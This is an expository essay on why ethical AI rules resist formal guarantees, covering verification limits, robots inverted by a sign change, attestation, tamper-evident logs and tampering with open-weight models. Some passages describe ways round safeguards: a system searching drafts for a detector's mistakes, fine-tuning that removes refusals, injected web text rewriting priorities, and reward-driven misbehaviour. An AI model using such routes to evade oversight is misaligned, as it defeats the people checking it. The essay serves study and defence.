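Suppose a detector catches 95% of manipulative messages, and a verified reasoner blocks every message that the detector flags. The other 5% still reach the user. The risk grows if the system writes many drafts and sends one that passes. With 100 manipulative drafts and independent detector errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Real errors are not independent, because similar drafts tend to fool the same detector, so the true figure would probably be lower. Even so, a system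 that searches for an unflagged draft is in effect searching for the detector's mistakes, and it can do this without violating the theorem that it never sends a flagged message.

People can estimate the error rate by labelling a sample of messages themselves, but the result of this test applies only to messages like those in the sample.

### What can be proved about neural networks

A detector of manipulation would almost certainly be a neural network. Existing proofs about such networks cover much simpler properties. In a common type of network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum, or 0 if it is negative. Every unit is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function that a solver can analyse exactly.

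For example, suppose a network with two units outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), and the requirement is that the output never exceeds 1. If x is below 0, both units are off and the output is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. If x is above 1, both are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. These three cases prove that the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many values of x.

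A network with n units can have up to 2^n patterns, so state explosion returns. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved properties of networks designed to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 such units. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Their solver could rule out most patterns without examining them one by one. Later tools have handled much larger image classifiers, mostly to prove that small changes to an image's pixels never change its label.

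Each of these requirements is a formula about the numbers that go into the network. "Straight ahead" is a range of angles, and "a small change" is a maximum difference per pixel. Nobody has a comparable formula that separates manipulative text from honest persuasion. A language model also has far too many possible inputs to check one by one, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^5,000 forms.

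In October 2026 Drechsler and Plump called verifying arbitrary language-model internals unrealistic with current techniques. They recommend proving properties of what surrounds the model, such as its tool calls, memory operations and individual safety-critical decisions. Dennis and Fisher also think that formally verifying purely learned ethics may be beyond present methods, but they still consider it worthwhile to write down the desired properties because testers can use them.

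Melo and colleagues propose a filter instead. A judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with one it accepts. The system then provably produces only outputs the judge accepts, however the network works inside. They identify defining the judge as the main difficulty. If the judge has to recognise manipulation, the guarantee again depends on an unproven detector.

### Fixed rules in an open-ended world

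Even a perfect detector would detect only the features that somebody had thought to define. In *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued that ethical rules can make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it. He attributed this to the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world.

Charisi and colleagues point out that ethical guidelines are usually very abstract, and that much of moral philosophy is about what goes wrong when people apply them to particular cases. A program can implement a term such as "harm" only under a restricted interpretation that somebody chose beforehand. Machines also lack the background judgment that people take for granted. In a problem the paper mentions, called Cake or Death, an agent is unsure whether it is ethical to kill people or to bake them a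 cake. Somebody has to give the machine the answer, which any person would know without a moral theory.

Rules that use n yes-or-no conditions can distinguish at most 2^n kinds of situation. If every condition has the same answer in two situations, the rules treat them alike. If the right actions differ, the rules must be wrong in at least one of the two, whatever their order or exceptions. The ALMI care robot's original rules had this problem because they could not distinguish users who refused help from users who were unconscious.

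Charisi and colleagues suggest that philosophers could work out the minimum set of judgments that a particular class of machines needs, instead of a general theory of right and wrong. Symbolic rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the context. A robot that cooks pasta has to deal with far fewer moral questions than a chatbot that anyone can ask about anything.

The machine could also stop and ask a person when it meets an unfamiliar situation. This helps if it can tell that the situation is unfamiliar, but it will not recognise a new situation that its rules do not distinguish from a familiar one. Doing nothing while it waits can also be the worst choice, as with the smart home that would not evacuate its residents. These replies support using fixed rules in a known setting, where they can improve behaviour, but they do not restore the guarantee that Brundage rejected.

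### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that guarantees are feasible even for very capable AI if designers build for them from the start. David Dalrymple and colleagues named and defined this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

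The definition takes account of several of the objections above. The world model only has to be detailed enough for the specification, not complete. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety. Where feasible, it should also include more outcomes than can really occur, as the abstract model of the robot approaching a person does. Designers can also use several world models, weighted by plausibility.

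Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro described provably safe systems as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Melo and colleagues consider their own undecidability result an argument for this position. They reason that since nobody can check an arbitrary AI after it is built, designers should assemble systems from components with proven properties.

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs are about systems of symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve biology, physics and human society. In his view, people cannot model these well enough, or measure their starting conditions accurately enough, to derive strong guarantees. Fetzer made a similar argument, but Dickson's is harder to answer because he argues that the models would be too poor to be useful, not just that they would fall short of certainty.

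Suppose a proof guarantees that the probability of a violation is at most p if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters is q. The overall probability of a violation is then at most p + q. If p is one in a million and q is 1%, that limit is about 1%, and improving the proof until p is one in a billion barely changes it. Using several world models reduces q only if at least one of them is adequate.

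The main question is therefore how small q can be. For collision warnings based on a few measured quantities, engineers can test the model against recorded flights and have good reason to think q is small, so guaranteed safety looks achievable. It is so far mostly a hope for an agent that advises millions of people, because it is hard to see how anyone could estimate q for such an agent, let alone show that q is small.

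### Proofs written by AI

The work involved used to be another strong objection to large-scale verification. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI has changed this very quickly. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had 13 million lines. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one checked, usually with a computer, all the way down to the basic rules of logic.

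On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in the proof language Lean, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. By the next day, volunteers had checked it, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied on only three standard axioms. One independent checker took less than half an hour to go through the whole proof.

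Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming set theory is consistent. The extra checks matter because developers had found a bug in Lean's own logic checker earlier in the year.

People had to vet the statement that the 17 million lines prove, but no one had to read the lines themselves. The vetting was done in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone proved it. The volunteers then used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

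Formal statements need careful checking to make sure they say what was intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, while Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The blog also examined 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

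The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the essential definitions alone fill about 5,600 lines. The blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the success of Axiom's system in proving the statement by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

That reasoning is sensible in mathematics, where a mistake in a definition often makes a theorem false and therefore unprovable. It fails for ethical rules because a rule that is too weak is easier to prove than the right one. For example, a very capable prover would immediately confirm the misprinted formula for Asimov's third law, but the proof would not be evidence that the formula expressed what anyone meant.

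Making proofs easier to produce still helps with several of the limits. Paulson notes that developers sometimes leave less critical functions unverified because of the cost, and they could now verify more of these functions. A checker that rejects any program without a proof would reject fewer safe programs. AI could also do much of the work of finding abstractions and splitting systems into parts. None of this makes a manipulation detector more accurate or reduces q, the chance that the world model is wrong.

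AI can also draft specifications. Drechsler and Plump suggest that a language model could turn policy documents into candidate rules, which formal tools would check for consistency and human experts would then approve. The experts could easily become the bottleneck, since a machine can produce rules much faster than people can read them closely. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warn that even in mathematics, formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage. Mathematicians at least start from Mathlib, whose definitions experts have vetted, while machine ethics has no comparable library for words such as "assent", "harm" and "manipulation".

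## Turning an ethical machine to unethical ends

A proof covers only the version of a program that the checker examined, and somebody can change the program afterwards. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) turned a helpful robot into a hostile one by altering a single line of code. In 2018 they presented a revised paper with the same title and experiment but a more pessimistic conclusion.

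### Two robots and two buttons

The experiment is based on the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and people bet on which cup it is under. A robotic assistant with X-ray vision could see the ball and stop its owner from choosing the wrong cup. In the laboratory, two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. Two NAO robots, each 60 cm tall, played the human and the assistant. They pressed a button by walking onto it. The assistant received the location of the correct button at the start of each trial. The "human" did not, and started walking towards one of the two buttons.

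The assistant could stay still, walk to either button, or point to either button. About once a second, a program called the ethical layer chose among these five actions:

1. It worked out which button the human was approaching from the direction of her movement.
2. It simulated where both robots would end up after each action. The simulation assumed that the human would go to any button the assistant pointed at, and that both robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.
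3. It scored the outcomes and carried out the action with the highest score, as long as the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2.

The score depends on how far a player ends up from the wrong button. At a distance of d metres, it is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player who ends at the wrong button scores 1 / (1 + e^2.5), or about 0.08. One who ends a metre away from it scores 1 / (1 + e^−7.5), or about 0.999. The layer calculates this score for the human (q_h) and for the assistant (q_e), and one line of code turns the two into the number that decides the robot's action:

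- Ethical robot: q = q_h
- Competitive robot: q = q_e
- Aggressive robot: q = −q_h

### One trial with three robots

Suppose the buttons are a metre apart, the assistant stands 70 cm from both, and the human is walking towards the wrong one. The simulation then gives these scores:

| Assistant's action | Where the human ends up | q_h | q_e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.989 |
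| Walk to the correct button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.999 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 25 cm from the wrong button | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | 0.989 |

(In the third row, the robots approach from opposite sides and each stops 25 cm short.)

The ethical robot points to the correct button, because that gives the human a score of 0.999. The competitive robot walks to the correct button itself. It gains only 0.01 over standing still, because the formula rewards it for distance from the wrong button but not for pressing the correct one. Three actions tie for the aggressive robot's best available score, −0.08. The published formula does not break this tie, but in the experiment the robot stayed still and let the human lose.

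The real robots behaved as follows:

| Version | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Assistant does nothing, and she wins | Assistant points to the correct button, and she changes course |
| Competitive | Assistant takes the correct button and blocks her way | Assistant takes the correct button, and she loses |
| Aggressive | Assistant points to the wrong button, and she changes course and loses | Assistant does nothing, and she loses |

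Vanderelst and Winfield show three runs for each of these six combinations, which is enough to demonstrate that the change works but not to measure how reliably. The task was also very simple. The assistant knew the right answer, overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the "human" always obeyed a pointing arm. A real person would probably stop trusting the aggressive assistant after losing a few times, and it would then be much less able to mislead her.

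### Knowledge of people's goals

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, conclude that building ethical robots inevitably makes it possible to build unethical ones. To help someone win the shell game, an assistant has to predict where she is going, how she will respond to a gesture, and which result she wants. An assistant designed to make her lose needs the same predictions. Vanderelst and Winfield also expect future ethical robots to need some understanding of people's weaknesses, desires and emotions, which would give unscrupulous people more to exploit.

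Much of this is true of any capable machine. Reversing the sign of its objective could make a route planner find the slowest way through traffic instead of the quickest, or make a program that designs medicines by penalising toxicity search for poisons, though neither program reasons about ethics. A robot that sells things also needs to predict what people want, and language models learn a lot about people from ordinary text before anyone trains them to behave well, so leaving ethics out of these systems would not remove their knowledge of people.

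The argument is stronger for machines that would otherwise be simple. A robot that stops whenever someone comes within half a metre doesn't need to know what that person wants. If its designers want it to give advice or prevent accidents, they have to add the ability to predict people's behaviour, and an attacker can then use that ability.

Vanderelst and Winfield also claim, more narrowly, that explicit ethics make a robot "uniquely vulnerable" to attack. They accept that hackers can break into any driverless car, but they think one without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon, because explicit rules concentrate control of the car's behaviour in a few places.

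The experiment does not test this claim, because it did not include a robot without an ethical layer for comparison. Someone with full access to such a robot could write a new routine for getting in people's way. That would take more work than adding a minus sign, though perhaps not much more, and the difference is shrinking as AI gets better at writing code.

How much damage one change can do also depends on the design. Many planning programs without any ethics penalize collisions and choose the path with the lowest total penalty, so an attacker could reverse the sign of that penalty as well. By contrast, if someone reversed the verdicts of Arkin's governor, the damage would depend on what the robot's controller proposed. The ethical layer in the shell game is more dangerous to invert because it generates its own options, including misleading gestures. Its designers can't simply delete the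 misleading gestures, because pointing left is helpful in one trial and harmful in the next.

### Proofs about an inverted robot

Vanderelst and Winfield do not discuss formal proofs, but their formula is simple enough to show what one would establish. Consider two properties that an engineer might verify:

- A: the robot never chooses an action if another available action has a higher q.
- B: the robot never chooses an action if another would, according to its simulation, leave the human farther from the wrong button.

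All three robots satisfy property A, because the altered line changes only the meaning of q. Only the ethical robot satisfies property B. In the trial above, the competitive and aggressive robots fail it because pointing to the correct button would have taken the human there.

So an engineer who verified only property A could get the same result for the aggressive robot as for the ethical one. The same applies to a reversed policy in the emergency-landing agent Ethan. Property B is better because it refers to what happens to the human. But proving B for the original program does not stop anyone from changing the line later, and the proof protects the user only if somebody repeats the check on the program that is running.

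The maker of an aggressive robot could even prove the opposite of B, that the robot never chooses an action if another would leave the human closer to the wrong button. This proof would be just as rigorous. A buyer who saw only the words "formally verified" could not tell the two robots apart.

### A sign error at OpenAI

A similar inversion once happened by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., OpenAI, 2019) describes training a language model on human ratings of its text. The training rewarded text that people would rate highly and penalized text that strayed too far from ordinary language.

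A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to get the lowest ratings while still writing fluently. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished.

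As in the shell game, the system built to recognise good results was equally effective at finding bad ones. The instructions to the raters were meant to keep explicit text out, but in effect they made it the target. The program kept running normally because maximising the wrong number doesn't cause a crash. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop the training, just as workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord when they see a fault.

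Restoring the original line makes the robot ethical again at once. A language model, however, keeps what it has learned from the faulty reward, so its developers have to retrain it or go back to an earlier copy.

This inversion was obvious to anyone who read the output, but subtler errors are harder to spot. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that researchers in the same project asked raters only to make sure that summaries were accurate, but the raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, so the models learned to copy. A dishonest manufacturer would probably choose a subtle change. For example, an assistant that recommended its maker's products slightly too often could go unnoticed for much longer than one that always pointed to the wrong button.

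### Later training can reverse learned values

Further training can weaken or reverse a language model's values, even though the original training spreads them across billions of numbers and there is no single line of code in which to change a sign. Research in 2025 and 2026 suggests that this can happen far more easily than one might expect.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) found that a small set of harmful preferences from one domain inverted a reward model's preferences in seven others. A reward model scores answers while another model learns, so a fault in it can spread to every model that learns from its scores.

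This is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Earlier studies cited in the same paper found it in language models too, including models trained only to cheat on harmless tasks. An attacker therefore does not have to reverse each of a model's values separately, and a developer could cause the same damage by accident.

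These findings count against the claim that explicit ethics are uniquely vulnerable, since the reward model had no written rules. They do fit the idea that concentrating judgments in one place is risky, because the same harmful data inverted the reward model more completely than the language model it was based on. Like q in the shell game, a reward model exists only to score outcomes. But the result comes from a single reward model, and other differences between the two networks might explain it.

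Explicit rules also make tampering easier to understand after an attack. Anyone who compares the aggressive robot's code with the original will find the altered line immediately. Comparing two versions of a neural network shows that the weights have changed, but not how the change affects the model's values, so people have to test its behaviour to find the effects.

### Whether to build explicit ethics at all

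Winfield changed his mind about this. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he wrote that the benefits of ethical robots "far outweigh the risks" and that driverless cars might leave people no choice. He hoped to prevent hacking by making robots authenticate their rules with a secure server, and the 2016 paper also called for legislation. But in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he expressed very serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

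The 2018 paper used the same experiment but covered more ways for things to go wrong. A manufacturer might secretly build in unethical behaviour to make money, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. Users or technicians might choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers might alter the ethics of a whole fleet of cars. Winfield still wanted designers to make every robot implicitly ethical, with good behaviour built in but no moral reasoning.

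He also continued to value explicitly ethical robots as a way to study moral behaviour. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply by eight researchers, he calls the few lines that hold a robot's ethical rules a "single point of vulnerability". If explicitly ethical robots ever came into use, he would want them held to tougher verification and validation standards than other robots.

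This reply answers *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), which argues that nobody has given a good reason to build machines that reason morally. People already prevent harm by adding safety features, such as the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on someone, or by limiting where they use a machine, such as keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want designers to build "safe robots" and propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, though research could continue. Their critique has little to do with hacking.

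They also doubt that moral reasoning would help a machine to prevent its own misuse, because it is often unclear what counts as misuse. In one of their examples, a woman who has been drinking tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. A rule against drunk driving would keep her there. Judged by the consequences, letting her drive might be right, unless she then killed someone on the road.

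Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that a simple car would be no better, because it could not take her danger into account at all. They accept that many machines, such as toasters, need only be safe. But they describe three kinds of situation in which safety is not enough:

- Doing nothing would allow harm, as when someone falls into a river and a robot could rescue her.
- The machine has to choose between people, as when a robotic nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
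- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses treatment.

In the joint reply, Fabio Fossa gives an example of the last kind. A robot carer could feed a patient without ever injuring her, and keep feeding her after she had decided, with a clear mind, to stop eating. The robot would be safe, but many people would consider its behaviour wrong.

Erica Neely, another of the eight, defends moral machines but calls preventing misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building them, because almost any object can be misused. People can drop heavy things out of windows, but nobody concludes that everything should be light. Although she is answering van Wynsberghe and Robbins, her point also applies to the shell game. To show that nobody should build an ethical robot, opponents need to show both that someone can invert it and that the extra danger outweighs the benefit.

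Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, address that comparison more directly, pointing out that people can also corrupt machines without ethical reasoning, so leaving it out does not solve the problem. Adding it might make a machine more resilient or introduce a new weakness. If the weakness that Vanderelst and Winfield describe is real, Cave and colleagues would count it heavily against building ethical machines. They also mention that a corrupted machine that is good at giving moral explanations could persuade people to accept what it does, a danger that the shell game shows only on a small scale.

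They suggest a useful test for when a machine needs ethical reasoning. Detecting that a person has walked into an automated factory may be difficult, but the right response is simply to shut everything down. Ethical reasoning becomes important only when nobody can write a specific rule in advance and the machine will face too many morally different situations to list. This test would rule out explicit ethics for most machines, which would also remove the risk of someone inverting those ethics.

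Driverless cars are the hardest case. Formosa and Ryan think these cars need explicit ethics because a car may have to decide whom to hit, with no time to ask a person. Winfield uses them as his main example of why explicit ethics are too risky, since one successful attack could affect thousands of cars. A car that always braked in its own lane would not have to make moral choices, but it would sometimes hit people it could have avoided. Which option is better depends on how often such emergencies occur and how often attackers succeed, and neither side estimates these rates.

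## Protecting the rules against tampering

How often attackers succeed depends on how much of the machine they already control. Most technical protections work well against outsiders, who start with no access to the software. They work less well against owners and operators, who have physical access to the machine and often need to repair or adjust it. They hardly work at all against the maker, who writes the software and normally decides which version counts as genuine.

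### Proving which rules a robot is running

Suppose a care robot takes its priorities from a table like Drechsler and Plump's, with protection of life at 100 and truthfulness at 50, and a regulator has approved the table. The regulator can check from a distance that the robot uses it:

1. The regulator calculates a hash of the file, a short code that depends on every character in it. Swapping the 100 and the 50 would give a completely different hash.
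2. The regulator signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce one.
3. When the robot starts, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the ethical reasoner and its table. If a check fails, the robot does not start. This is secure start-up.
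4. A security chip records each component as it loads, using the formula new record = H(old record, hash of component), where H is the hash function. Later software cannot erase an earlier entry.
5. The regulator's server sends the robot a random number. The chip signs this number and its record with a key that never leaves the chip.
6. The server checks that a genuine chip made the signature, that the random number is the one it has just sent, and that the record matches the approved software.

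Engineers call the last three steps remote attestation. The random number stops a robot that has been tampered with from replaying a report it made before the change. *AI Identity* (2026), which reviews standards for AI agents, describes the chip as the anchor of this chain of trust.

A successful check is evidence that the machine started with the approved software. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on how well the protected hardware works, whether the list of approved versions is current, and how much one trusts the hardware's manufacturer.

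The check covers only the components that the chip records. In the shell game, Vanderelst and Winfield altered the program that scores outcomes, so a signature on a separate file of rules would have missed the change. Blocking a camera's view changes no software, so the record stays the same.

For an agent built on a language model, the rules may be in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any request. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a monitor that compares an agent's model, tools and system prompt hash with the approved versions before the agent runs, and blocks the agent if anything differs. The simulation has no security chip or signed reports, so it tests the logic of the check but not its resistance to attack. The monitor also checks only once, when a request first arrives.

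An agent can start with approved software and still misbehave later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) therefore presents a system that attests whether the agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job.

### Owners and operators

Vanderelst and Winfield suggested a simpler remote check in 2016. A robot would connect to a secure server to authenticate its ethical rules, and failed authentication would disable the robot. They thought this feasible but unlikely to deter "determined unethical designers, or hackers".

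Their doubt is justified if the check is ordinary software on the robot, because a person who can rewrite the rules can probably delete the check too. Secure start-up makes this harder, but a skilled owner could replace the whole control computer. The new computer would fail attestation, but the server could only withhold what the robot needs from outside, such as maps or software updates. It could not stop the motors. A dishonest designer could bypass the check even more easily by leaving it out or setting up a server that approves everything.

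Disabling robots also carries risks. An attacker could switch off every care robot in a building just by blocking the connection, including one whose user has just fallen. Designers could let robots work offline for a day, but a tampered robot could then keep working for a day too. A car that fails the check on a motorway has to pull over before it shuts down, so someone has to specify and verify what a machine does when it is disabled.

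Attestation can also protect users from an agent's operator, who might falsely claim that a well-known safety filter checks every answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), the filter runs in a protected region of the processor and controls everything that enters or leaves the operator's agent. Each answer comes with a signed document that links it to the filter, and the user can check this document without seeing the agent's code. The document proves only that the filter ran, so a manipulative message that the filter misses still arrives with a valid document.

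Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof that its action satisfies an agreed formal policy. Anyone could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its computation. Tampering with the agent would then achieve little, because an action that broke the policy could not come with a valid proof. But if the policy is "call support only if the user assents", an operator who can falsify the record of the user's assent can still obtain a valid proof.

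### Who may edit the rules

Some people must be able to change a system's rules, so the system has to distinguish them from everyone else. Drechsler and Plump suggest writing limits on who or what can change the rules as formal requirements, alongside the ethical ones. One of their examples is "only authenticated teachers may change priorities", where the teachers are the people who guide the system's development. Another is that untrusted input must never modify the specification.

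In temporal logic, the requirement about teachers could be

G(priorities change → teacher authenticated)

A model checker could test this against every sequence of logins, logouts and requests for changes. The result would depend on what "authenticated" means in the model. If it stays true after a teacher has walked away from the keyboard, a stranger could change the priorities without violating the formula. Requiring a teacher's signature on every change would prevent this.

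The requirement about untrusted input is harder to check because it means comparing two runs. If the teachers do the same things in both runs and only the untrusted input differs, the resulting specification must be the same. Suppose a teacher logs in and asks a language model to tidy the table, and the model has just read a web page where someone has written that privacy deserves priority 100. Copying that number into the table would satisfy the formula about teachers, because a teacher is logged in, but it would violate the requirement about untrusted input, because a different web page would have led to a different table.

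Taken literally, that requirement also rules out Drechsler and Plump's own suggestion of having a language model draft rules from policy documents, since those documents come from outside. The requirement therefore needs an exception for drafts that an expert has approved, and the protection then depends on how well the expert reads them.

Neither requirement stops an authenticated teacher from swapping the 100 and the 50, though having two people sign each change would make this harder. Drechsler and Plump leave all of this to future work and have not yet proved that any system meets either requirement.

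### Rules that have to change

The strictest protection would be to accept only one hash forever, but that would also block repairs, such as shortening the ALMI robot's four-minute ban on calling for help. Some systems are deliberately easy to update, including the enforcement software in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. An administrator controls its configuration and inspects its logs. Anyone who controls that configuration or the interface for uploading rules can control the robot's ethics.

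A common compromise is to accept any file with a valid signature from an approved person. But the old rules with the four-minute ban still have a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall them. The robot can prevent this by storing a version number that only goes up. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising generative models with protected hardware, addresses a similar danger within a single task. It signs the policy together with the user's request and the applicable regulations, so nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy.

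The signer has to repeat the conflict checks and proofs for each version, because a signature does not replace them. The security chip also has to record the new file when the file loads, or its record will still describe the old one. Designers need to decide what happens to duties already under way. For example, if a user refuses help and the new rules arrive two minutes later, they need to have specified whether the old four-minute ban still applies.

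Some changes do not need a regulator. Charisi and colleagues suggest that the user of a care robot could set her own level of privacy or choose from a few presets, whereas the law might fix the ethical settings of a driverless car. One file could hold both kinds of setting, with a signature protecting the fixed settings and the permitted range of the adjustable ones. Charisi and colleagues also note that with symbolic rules, designers can verify that the adjustable settings never violate more general principles. For example, four settings with three levels each give only 81 combinations, and a program can check them all before the robot reaches its user.

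### The maker

A maker who holds the signing key can sign the rules of an aggressive robot as easily as those of an ethical one. Every later signature check will pass, because the robot is running the version its maker approved. Preventing this requires someone other than the maker to decide which versions to approve, and that person needs to understand the rules.

Charisi and colleagues propose a readable ethics file that would help guard against tampering. They imagine writing it in a standard Ethics Markup Language, perhaps based on the widely used data format XML. Regulators would compare the file with ethical standards, which did not exist when the paper was written. A digital signature would partly protect the file from hackers by making changes detectable without hiding the contents.

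A dishonest maker could still install an exemplary ethics file and write a program that ignores it. The regulator would also have to examine the program's source code, compile it and confirm that the result has the same hash as the program on the robot. This works for a small ethical governor, but it is much less useful if a neural network decides whether a person is in danger, because reading the code would not reveal how the network makes that decision.

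| Protection | Outsider | Owner or operator | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and secure start-up | Blocks changes made without the key | Blocks most changes, short of replacing the hardware | No effect if the maker holds the key |
| Remote attestation | Reveals altered software | Reveals it, and others can then refuse service | Works only if someone else approves the versions |
| Verified access control | Blocks unauthorised edits | Limits each person to certain settings | The maker can supply a different program |

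### The ethical black box

In 2017 Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. Charisi and colleagues want it to record the internal states of the ethical governor, so that after an accident an investigator can find out why the robot made a wrong decision. Such a recorder can also help to show that something changed, when, and perhaps who was responsible. This may deter people who expect an investigation, although the recorder cannot prevent tampering.

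*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a data recorder for social robots. The robot sends data to the recorder but receives none back, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Others store the time, motor commands, actual motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them.

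The draft is better suited to investigating accidents than sabotage. Recording the robot's decisions is optional, and there is no dedicated field for the version of its ethical rules, although manufacturers can define their own fields. Once the memory is full, each new record replaces the oldest. A recorder that holds 36,000 records and writes one per second keeps ten hours of data, so if someone alters the rules and lets the robot run overnight, new records could overwrite the evidence of when the change happened.

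Each record also ends with a checksum, a number calculated from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage, but a person who edits a record can calculate a new one. A security chip could sign the records instead, and the robot could regularly send copies elsewhere. Even then, the recorder depends on the robot's controller, which could report false reasons if someone tampered with it. Investigators would have to look for contradictions, such as a logged reason of "assisting the user" when the motor positions show the robot blocking her way.

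People also have to know how to use the data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) presents a draft framework for investigating accidents with social robots as rigorously as air or rail accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident in which a volunteer wore a robotic exoskeleton. Other volunteers acted as investigators. They interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the log to try to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent a recurrence. The exercise tested how people investigate an accident, which is easier than investigating sabotage by someone who has tried to mislead the investigators.

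### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their language models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model controls it as fully as its maker does and can run it without signatures, servers or recorders, so any protection has to be in the weights.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not provide lasting protection. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. In every model, at least one kind greatly increased compliance with harmful requests while leaving its general abilities largely intact. They also cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of further training, while outside testers find that even the best defences last only several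 hundred. (In each step, the training program adjusts the weights using a small batch of text.)

A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights to remove text related to biological threats. A program first searched each document for terms on a list, and more than 90% of the documents passed. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then examined the rest, which added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document.

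The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid another safeguard that developers add after training.

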